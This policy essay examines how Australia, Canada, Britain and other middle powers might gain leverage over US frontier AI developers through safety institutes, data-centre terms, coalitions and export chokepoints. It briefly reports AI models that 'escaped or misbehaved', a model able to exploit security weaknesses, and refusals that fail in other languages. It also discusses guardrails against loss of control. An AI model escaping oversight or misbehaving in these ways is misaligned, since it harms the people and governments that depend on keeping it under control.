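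The break-in explains the new safety duties but not the decision to legislate, which the government announced in July, two months before OpenAI reported the break-in. By early December there was still no bill, and the government had not said how large the penalties would be. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has said the company would support compulsory reporting of such incidents, which is probably the duty that would burden it least.

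### What the safety institute can see

The December plan gave A$29.9 million (about $19.5 million) to establish an AI Safety Institute. Britain's institute has had about £66 million a year. According to the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the plan, the new institute monitors and tests AI, shares what it learns and advises existing regulators. The plan did not announce any power for the institute to demand a model from a developer.

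Australia became a founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, though it did not yet have an institute of its own. It was still setting one up in May 2026, when it signed a cooperation agreement with Britain. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) says the two institutes aim to share information on new risks and on how to test for them.

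The British route is limited because Britain's institute also depends on the developers' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies might not let the institute test their new models, and that Anthropic had already declined once that month. If they can refuse the most experienced public testers outside the United States, they can also refuse a new institute in Canberra.

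Abigail Bradshaw, who runs the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence agency, told a parliamentary inquiry that her agency could use the most advanced models. But it was "learning largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" about models that had escaped or misbehaved, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026).

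Under the November plan, the institute would assess the models, and the new regulator could penalise companies that refused, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the qualified testers were in the plan. Compulsory tests will be of little use if the testers miss what is wrong, though the institute has hired some Australians back from Silicon Valley.

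### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Amodei and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, signed a memorandum between Anthropic and Australia on 1 April 2026, and the Australian Government (2026) published the full text. Anthropic intends to hold technical exchanges with the institute, use its own data to study AI's effects on the Australian economy, and follow the government's expectations for data centres. In return, the government offers little beyond cooperation, since the memorandum rules out any preference in public contracts, grants or regulation.

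The memorandum is "not intended to have legal effect", so neither side could sue over a broken promise. Anthropic describes its commitments more generously than the text does, saying it will share findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. Neither the memorandum nor Anthropic's description promises Australia access to a model before its release. The memorandum comes closest to addressing how models are made when it lists "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values" among the things that the company and the public service might explore together.

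Its weakness also left Canberra free. Seven months after signing, the government could propose binding duties for Anthropic without breaking its word.

OpenAI's main commitment is commercial. In December 2025 it signed a memorandum with NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre company, to plan a large AI site at Eastern Creek in western Sydney, at a reported cost of A$7 billion. By November 2026 The Straits Times described OpenAI as involved in building a huge data centre on the city's outskirts. As far as is publicly known, the project gives the Australian government no access to OpenAI's models and no say in how the company builds them. Companies can also use a data centre for years to answer customers' requests without ever training a frontier model there.

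### An ally without special rights

Washington has usually treated Australia as one of its closest partners. The diffusion rule of January 2025 placed it in the top tier for access to chips, though Australia had no part in that decision. The June 2026 order did not distinguish close partners from other countries. Australians lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks like everyone else, despite Australia's memorandum with Anthropic, its founding signature on Pax Silica and its membership of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

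No Australian agency has publicly said what it lost in June, and the government is not known to have protested formally. In his July speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese warned that a country that always depends on somebody else "will always be vulnerable". He blamed the instability of the 2020s in general and did not mention the order.

His officials were more direct in September. Bradshaw told the inquiry that ASD's access to frontier models was "entirely reliant on digital connection with the United States". Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI officer, said the armed forces could not use technology based abroad, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". The order had shown that this could happen, but the officials may have had other risks in mind, such as a war cutting the undersea cables.

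IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) reports that Australia nevertheless signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. It had announced its regulator five days earlier. Australia could evidently agree with Washington about supply chains and still propose rules for American companies. But one of the declaration's planned working groups is on "pro-innovation policy frameworks", and American officials could easily use it to object once there is a bill.

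Australia has also regularly taken part in wider talks. It signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, and later the Paris statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign. In September 2025 its foreign minister, Penny Wong, warned the UN Security Council about AI and nuclear weapons, although Australia had no seat on the council. Australia helped negotiate the Council of Europe's treaty but had not signed it by late 2025. These choices show some independence from Washington, but Australia risked little by making them, since none of the texts gave it authority over a developer.

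### The age limit and the copyright refusal

Australia has already made large American technology companies change what they do there once. Since 10 December 2025, the biggest social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep Australians under 16 from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Within about five weeks, the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the country's online safety regulator, or more than two for every Australian aged ten to fifteen. This figure does not measure how many teenagers opened new accounts or borrowed somebody else's.

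Albanese said in July that more than twenty other countries had introduced or were introducing their own age limits. He presents this as a model for AI, and it is a good example of setting a standard.

In October 2025 the government refused to create a copyright exception for text and data mining. AI companies had lobbied for the exception, which would have let them copy books, songs and journalism for training without permission. Albanese said in July that using such work without the artist's control was "theft".

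But copyright law is territorial. An Australian court can deal with copying in Sydney, while American law generally governs copying the same novel in a Texas data centre. Developers therefore train elsewhere. Jenna Priestley, an official in the Attorney-General's Department, told the inquiry that Australian rights holders had "very limited control and payment" when companies used their material. Some Australian authors may have got more from an American case, Anthropic's 2025 settlement of $1.5 billion over pirated books, which offered roughly $3,000 for each eligible work.

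The refusal prevented one kind of training in Australia, but AI companies could still train on Australian work elsewhere. By September the government was considering a compromise that would let companies train on copyrighted material if they reached paid agreements with a substantial number of rights holders. Many artists objected that companies should need an agreement with every rights holder. Because companies could train elsewhere, the government had a reason to offer them better terms, and officials hoped that training in Australia would give the government more control over payment.

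### Why a rule for Australian users doesn't reach training

A platform can obey the age limit by checking only accounts in Australia. Instagram's engineers, for example, need not change anything for users in Indonesia. A chatbot company could check Australians' ages in much the same way.

A change in training usually affects every market. A hypothetical developer earns 2 per cent of its worldwide revenue in Australia. If an age check costs it 5 per cent of its Australian revenue, it loses only 0.1 per cent of its worldwide revenue and will probably comply. If a change in training makes its model 3 per cent less valuable in every country, it loses 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which is more than it would lose by leaving Australia.

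The Medicare break-in, like the one at Hugging Face, happened before any customer was using the model. A company with no Australian customers could have done the same, and a threat to close the Australian market would not have deterred it.

Australia's proposed duties are meant to reach further than the age limit because they cover development as well as use. Some of them may work. OpenAI already writes safety frameworks for California and the EU, so publishing one in Australia would take it little extra effort, and timely reports would help ASD protect government websites. Australia could learn much more about frontier models this way without being able to change them.

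### The debate over where to train and whom to trust

The Australian government wants companies to train AI models in Australia. Anna-Maria Arabia, the head of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier supply chain, which meant attracting "training compute". A company that trained a model in Sydney would be on Australian territory, and the government could set conditions before the data centre was built.

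In October, Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommended that companies give Australian security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in the country, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted independent experts placed inside the leading companies. Its final report, in November, also called for computing capacity reserved for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

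Bradshaw supports training by American companies partly because she thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are "several leagues ahead" of their competitors. Hers is the most practical version of alignment with the United States among the main positions in Australia. Scott Farquhar, a co-founder of the software company Atlassian and chair of the Tech Council of Australia, went further in 2025. He wanted the copyright exception and also proposed "digital embassies", which are data centres on Australian land that would operate under another country's law. His plan might attract more investment, but Australia would give up the authority that Arabia hopes to gain.

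Hosting a model in Australia would protect the country from a broken cable better than from an order by the US government. OpenAI would still be an American company, and the US government could forbid it to serve Australians even from a data centre in Sydney. The Australian government could then keep the service running only if it took control of the machines, and it would need people who knew how to operate them. A company could also run its less sensitive training in Australia and keep the important runs at home, where Australia's conditions would not apply.

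Those worries support the case for domestic capacity. Crozier wants the computing power, the data and the decisions about military AI all to be in Australia. Amir Karton, a chemist who directs an AI institute at the University of New England, warned in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) that growing reliance on closed foreign services put data security and intellectual property at risk. The start-up Sovereign Australia AI has ordered 256 Nvidia Blackwell chips to train models for Australian users. Those might be enough for a useful model that handles government documents, but they are far too few for a frontier model.

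Australia marks some secrets AUSTEO, for "Australian Eyes Only". The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that this label can protect a secret but doesn't determine who controls a capability built from it. For instance, if the defence department used classified data to adapt an American model, it might keep the data to itself but still lose access to the model.

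*AI needs trust*, another Lowy Institute article, favours wider cooperation. It argues that AI arms control will fail unless somebody can check that governments keep their commitments, and that Australia can provide this verification. Australia has some experience, since it hosts more stations in the global network that detects nuclear tests than almost any other country. But those stations detect shaking ground and radioactive particles, whereas AI inspectors would have to enter data centres and understand what was running there. Australia is well suited to building a coalition for this work because both Washington and many Asian governments are willing to talk to it. It would need a much stronger AI institute of its own, however, so it would still have to build domestic capacity.

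### What Australia could withhold

Something that others want gives a country leverage only if the country could bear to withhold it. By that standard, Australia's best-known assets are among its weakest sources of leverage.

| What Australia has | Why Americans want it | Could Australia credibly withhold it? |
|---|---|---|
| Land and energy | Space and sunlight for data centres | Yes, until construction starts |
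| Customers | A small market with heavy AI use | For one product or company, perhaps; for all American models, hardly |
| Minerals | Lithium and rare earths from a friendly country | Only at great cost to its own miners and its alliance |
| Intelligence ties | Regional knowledge and the Pine Gap satellite ground station | Almost certainly not |
| Testing expertise | Extra testers and knowledge of Australian systems | Yes, but developers would barely notice |

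In October 2025 Prime Minister Albanese and President Trump signed a framework to develop critical minerals together, with projects worth up to $8.5 billion. Withholding minerals over AI access would wreck an agreement that Australia wanted in order to build its own processing industry. The intelligence ties are even harder to use as leverage. Australia relies on American intelligence and plans to buy American nuclear-powered submarines, so neither government would believe a threat to close the joint intelligence base at Pine Gap over AI access.

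Australia could more plausibly refuse a company access to Australian customers, but the company can also withdraw. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week over a bill that would make platforms pay publishers. The government amended the bill and Facebook restored the news. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine over the same bill but never did. If Canberra threatened to ban AI models, it would face the further difficulty that its own cyber defenders use them.

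Albanese emphasises Australia's land and energy as assets, and he has set conditions on their use. Companies building the next generation of large data centres must pay for their grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. A site that draws 500 megawatts around the clock uses about 4.4 terawatt-hours a year. Solar farms average about a quarter of their maximum output, so the owner would need roughly 2,000 megawatts of panels to match that use, plus storage or other supplies for the night. Companies may well accept this where land is cheap and the sun is strong.

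Companies are less likely to accept Australia's terms if Malaysia or a Gulf state asks for nothing similar, and Australian officials have weakened their own position by publicly calling local training "a matter of urgency". Albanese warned that Australian states and councils could negotiate separately, which would let a developer play them off against one another. He said that Australia could not reopen negotiations after companies had "built whatever they want, wherever they want". Work on OpenAI's Sydney site has begun, but the law meant to set the terms has not yet reached parliament.

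## Canada, Britain and proposals for middle powers to act together

Australia would bargain from a stronger position alongside other countries. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, made the best-known case for this at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. He described a "rupture" in the world order and urged middle powers to work together so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). He called his method, which uses a different group of partners for each problem, "variable geometry".

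### From Davos to a stake in Cohere

Canada once planned to regulate AI much as the EU does. In 2022 its government introduced a general AI bill that left the criteria for "high-impact" systems to later regulations. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes three policies that replaced it: building Canada's own computing power and companies, legislating against particular harms, and forming coalitions issue by issue.

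The most concrete results so far are financial. In 2024 the Canadian government promised C$2 billion for computing power. On 29 October 2026, at the Mila research institute in Montreal, Carney committed up to C$1.6 billion for a stake in Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Cohere concentrates on models for businesses and governments, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). The other investors include Bell, a Canadian telecoms company, the Schwarz Group, which owns the German supermarket chain Lidl, and Nvidia. The stake should give the government some influence over Cohere, but the company will still need chips that are subject to American export law.

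Meta has committed C$13 billion to a data centre in Alberta, more than three times the two Canadian commitments combined. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the "real digital divide" was between a handful of companies and every government, including the American one.

Canada's other steps commit it to less. Its June strategy, AI for All, is largely voluntary. It contains little on safety, as Ha (2026) pointed out in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. In October Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, showcased the country's AI alliance with Germany at a conference in September, as Hogg (2026) reports in *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*. The alliance is a political agreement, though the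 Schwarz Group's money gives it some commercial substance.

Canada has therefore spent its money on a backup. If another American order cut off Claude, Canadian ministries could turn to Cohere, but they would still have no say in how Anthropic builds or tests its models.

### Britain's influence through testing

Britain has tried to gain a say in how AI is governed by becoming good at testing models. Its AI Security Institute, founded by the government in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examines some of the most powerful models before release. Developers give its researchers access to a model, and the researchers try to make it do dangerous things and tell the company what they found. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, write that the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. In April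 the institute showed that Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from its work.

Cavanaugh and Singer compare these tests to crash-testing a car, but a government can ban a car that fails, while the institute can only tell the developer about the problem. The developer can also refuse the test, as Anthropic did with one new model in September. The June order still affected Britain, despite the institute's work on Fable 5.

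A law could make the tests compulsory. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* calls on Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, to deliver it. From the Conservative side, Balayev's *Why Conservatives should take AI seriously* (2026) argues that independent evaluation should be an international norm and not "a voluntary courtesy".

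The government has a reason to hesitate, because a company that objected to the law could delay releasing its models in Britain, and the institute would then see them only after everybody else. Britain has one advantage over Australia, which is that Google DeepMind is based in London, so some of the people who build frontier models work under British law. But Google has owned DeepMind since 2014 and controls what it makes. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats the sale, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss.

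British Progress's *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* argues that Britain should gain enough bargaining power before the next general election to be sure of keeping its access to advanced AI. Testing by Britain's AI testing institute could contribute to that power. The institute gives developers free expert help in finding faults, and a clean report from it reassures their foreign customers. But developers could probably manage without either, since American testers and private firms do similar work.

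Britain has also tried to share its expertise. In April 2026 its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and to publish best practice on testing at a meeting of national institutes in July, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institutes belong to a network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 by ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The institutes have run joint tests, including some of AI agents in several languages. Testing in several languages is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Korean or Swahili.

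The network lets a small institute borrow methods that it could not develop alone, but it does not provide unreleased models, which only their developers can share, usually in confidence. Two Chatham House articles from 2026 ask Britain to make more use of the resources it has. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* argues that middle powers already see the need to cooperate and that Britain should advance the effort. *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* draws on earlier cyber crises to argue that these countries are stronger together. Cyber defence is a sensible place to start, since a hospital in Toronto and one in Leeds run much of the same software, and a warning about a flaw is easy to share.

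### Carnegie's four futures

A country's choice between testing AI, building its own models and doing something else should depend on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment sort the possibilities by how fast AI progresses and by the frontier premium, the gap between the best models and cheap substitutes.

| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | "Adopt for Advantage": put cheap models to good use before competitors do | "Tiered Access": negotiate a place among the favoured customers |
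| **Fast progress** | "Transform or Die": reorganise firms and public services quickly | "Chokepoint World": hold something the leading country needs |

In the Chokepoint World scenario, American security agencies would push to restrict models with much stronger cyber and military abilities than Mythos, leaving some countries with access and others without. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the ones that threaten middle powers most. They also warn against waiting for certainty, pointing to Taiwan, which bet on semiconductors in the early 1980s.

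Anton Leicht has recommended three strategies, which suit different parts of this table. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, he wanted countries to find a bottleneck between AI progress and its real-world effects. A year later, in *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued that middle powers could compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their economies and governments. In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht favours building frontier models jointly. The three strategies are compatible, but few governments could afford all of them.

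By late 2026 progress was fast. The premium was small for customer support but large for finding software flaws, so a country's tax office could be in "Transform or Die" while its cyber defenders were already close to "Chokepoint World".

### With a chokepoint and without one

The Netherlands has the best-known chokepoint of any middle power. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In Chokepoint World, the Dutch government could offer continued supply in return for guaranteed access to the best models. Chatham House recommends this kind of exchange to countries with a speciality, but wants them to negotiate directly with the AI companies.

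The threat behind such an offer would be slow to take effect and hard to target. Washington cut off two models in one evening, but a ban on new lithography machines would leave existing ones running and reduce chip production only after months or years. Withdrawing ASML's maintenance engineers would disrupt production sooner. Either measure would hurt TSMC in Taiwan before it hurt a developer in California. The machines also contain American parts, and Brookings points out that US export rules cover some chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. The Dutch government has so far used its control over ASML's exports mainly against China, largely at Washington's urging.

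When a government carries out a threat to restrict exports, it also encourages customers to find another supplier. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own producers. ASML's machines would take much longer to copy, but the Dutch government would have to expect others to try.

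Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold. As long as the premium is small, this matters little, because a Kenyan ministry can download the same open-weight models as a Dutch one. Its problem is finding the computers and engineers to use them. In Tiered Access, Kenya could offer clean electricity or diplomatic support and hope for a decent place in the queue. In Chokepoint World, its best chance would be to join a group that included the Netherlands, but it is not obvious why the Dutch would use their leverage on Kenya's behalf.

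### What the proposals would cost

Chatham House's paper describes four approaches. A country can *specialise*, as the Netherlands and Taiwan have. It can *align* with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it traded capital and energy for American models and data centres. It can *share* sovereignty by pooling money and rules, as EU members do. Or it can *hedge*, like Japan, which uses American chips and frontier models but funds Japanese-language models for government services.

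Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool their strengths in robots and industrial AI, starting with Japan's Noetra project. Liu prefers small coalitions of countries with complementary skills. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) suggests that "technological swing states", such as South Korea, Singapore and India, could mediate between the United States and China.

| Proposal | Cost | Who would have to agree |
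|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Years of heavy investment in one or two niches | The government and its own companies |
| Align | Investment, and some freedom to work with the other side | Washington or Beijing |
| Share | Joint funds and some national control | Every member of the group |
| Hedge | Expensive integration and scarce experts | Mainly the government itself |
| Pool industrial AI (Brookings) | Several hundred billion dollars over several years | Europe, Japan and South Korea |
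| Build a joint frontier model (Leicht) | About $500 billion over four years | Several finance ministries, and Washington if the chips are American |
| Small coalitions (Liu) | No estimate | A few governments and the companies involved |
| Mediate (Tran) | Probably little more than good testing institutes | Both the United States and China |

Aligning with a superpower is the quickest way to get good technology, but it depends on that superpower staying willing to supply it. Chatham House published its paper four months before the June order, and its advice to put access guarantees and the grounds for suspension into a formal agreement now looks prudent. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that democracies with some influence over AI should help the United States against China and make sure they get continued access in return. It admits that securing this access is hard. Once they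 have helped, Washington has less reason to provide it.

Leicht's joint model would cost about $125 billion a year. The G7 countries other than the United States could afford that, since it is roughly 0.6 per cent of their combined output. But five American companies were expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone, so the coalition could spend that much and still be a distant third.

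The Brookings paper avoids that race by choosing uses where customers care who controls the system, such as power grids, hospitals and railways. It acknowledges that plausible European and national funds come to tens of billions, not hundreds. New common EU revenue would need the agreement of all 27 governments and national ratification, so the paper proposes starting instead with what governments already buy. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and 1 per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". A binding promise to buy also helps a company borrow. Even if the plan worked, it would give its members better industrial AI but only an indirect say over frontier models.

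Liu's example of a small coalition is the supply chain for light-based components in AI chips. It depends on specialist companies from France, Israel, Sweden and the United States, so no single country controls it. But those companies came together through ordinary trade, and one of them is American. To use the supply chain as leverage, the governments would have to agree on what they wanted and when they would withhold supplies, which they have not done.

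Mediation takes few resources and depends most on trust. Tran argues that neither superpower can reliably verify the other's AI capabilities or promises, and that even developers only partly understand their models, so influence passes to whoever runs credible audits and certification. A swing state can delay its commitments, side with each superpower on different issues, or translate between their rules. In 2025, Singapore showed that some of this is possible by bringing together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research.

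Auditing a Chinese laboratory for an American government would be much harder. All three of Tran's states have signed the Pax Silica declaration and none has joined China's new AI organisation, so Beijing may not regard them as neutral. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, but a draft State Department letter, which may never have been sent, would forbid countries in Pax Silica to take part in a conflicting initiative.

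### The "mirage"

The Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* challenges the idea behind most of these plans. It is about middle powers in general and doesn't discuss AI, but its three objections all apply.

Middle powers want different things. Carney called on them to resist coercion by great powers, while Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, spoke of a "common sense" balance between Washington, Beijing and Brussels. Some of the newer middle powers are authoritarian. In the past the United States brought these countries together, and nobody has replaced it.

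They also depend on Washington for their security. Weeks after Davos, Carney supported the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, then said he had done so with "some regret". Britain refused to let American forces use its bases for the strikes but later allowed it. Washington is also less tolerant than it was. President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Ottawa went ahead with a trade deal with China.

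AI may make this dependence worse. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that rapid AI progress could widen the gap between middle and great powers just when middle powers expect to gain influence. The State Department's draft letter objected to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China. Brookings reads the wording as broad enough to cover a group of middle powers with no connection to China.

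The third objection is that each country can do better by making its own deal. Suppose three countries with chokepoints together ask Washington for guaranteed access, worth 100 to each. If they stay united, they have a 60 per cent chance of getting it, so the attempt is worth 60 to each and 180 in all. Washington then offers a private deal worth 70 to whichever country accepts first. If one accepts, the chance for the other two falls to 20 per cent, so they can expect 20 each and the total drops to 110. Each country therefore has a reason to leave before the others do, even if all three are sincere about solidarity.

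A coalition can change these numbers. Brookings proposes giving members access to shared computing, models and public contracts only while they keep contributing. If a country lost benefits worth 15 by leaving, the private deal would be worth 55, less than staying. But the coalition has to create those benefits first, and until then it is easy to break up.

### What coalitions have delivered

Middle powers can organise some things without Washington, and the sceptics are wrong if they deny this. After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership in 2017, the eleven remaining countries finished the trade agreement without it, and Britain later joined. The Atlantic Council replies that Washington put up little resistance at the time.

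In 2020, after the United States had blocked new judges at the World Trade Organization, the EU, Canada, Australia and others created their own appeals system. Its first ruling came in 2022, in a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries. The system gave its members binding decisions despite American obstruction, but those decisions could not bind the United States, which never joined. A coalition on AI would have the same limit. Its members could demand the same safety tests for every model their governments buy, but they could not order OpenAI to change a model it kept for its own use.

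Joint industrial projects have a mixed record. Airbus had capital, binding orders from airlines and a company responsible for the product, and it became Boeing's equal after about thirty years. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association and many members but little capital and nobody responsible for a product. It has produced no competitor to the American cloud companies. By that comparison, Canada's stake in Cohere and ASML's €1.3 billion investment in Mistral in 2025 are more promising starts than another declaration would be. ASML's investment linked a Dutch supplier that chipmakers depend on to a French AI developer without a treaty.

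The June order is the most direct test of joint action on AI, and it supports the sceptics. The allies had a shared grievance, a G7 meeting within days and, between them, control over lithography machines and memory chips. They made no joint demand, and France and the European Commission sought access separately. They may have had too little time to organise before the models became available again, or too little reason to do so.

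### Joint restraint and how to enforce it

Some people want middle powers to restrain frontier development itself. A country outside the race has to hope that the winner avoids a war, keeps control of its AI and then respects weaker countries' independence, but it cannot ensure any of this. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) proposes that Britain use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek guardrails against loss of control. It acknowledges that this needs the support of the United States and China.

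If either refused, the others would have to enforce the guardrails from outside. They could agree on a limit, such as no training run above a certain size without inspection, and refuse chips, memory and chipmaking machines to any country whose developers ignored it. South Korean companies make most of the advanced memory that AI chips need, so South Korea would have to take part. It would lose some of its best customers and defy the United States, which keeps about 28,500 troops there. Brookings expects Washington to threaten to withhold chip licences and use security ties as leverage even against a coalition that only wanted more choice of suppliers, and an embargo would provoke a much stronger reaction.

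The coalition would also struggle to know when to act. Its inspectors could not enter a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, and a fixed limit on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. An embargo would not disable the chips that developers already own, most of which are in the United States. It would slow the construction of new data centres but might not affect a dangerous training run already under way.

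Middle powers have led a ban without the great powers before. Canada hosted the signing of the treaty against anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined, though the United States, China and Russia did not. Each member could destroy its own mines, but most members of an AI coalition have no frontier models to give up. They could refuse to host training runs above a set limit. This would affect Chinese companies that train in South-East Asia and American ones looking for cheap electricity abroad, but those companies could train their models at home instead.
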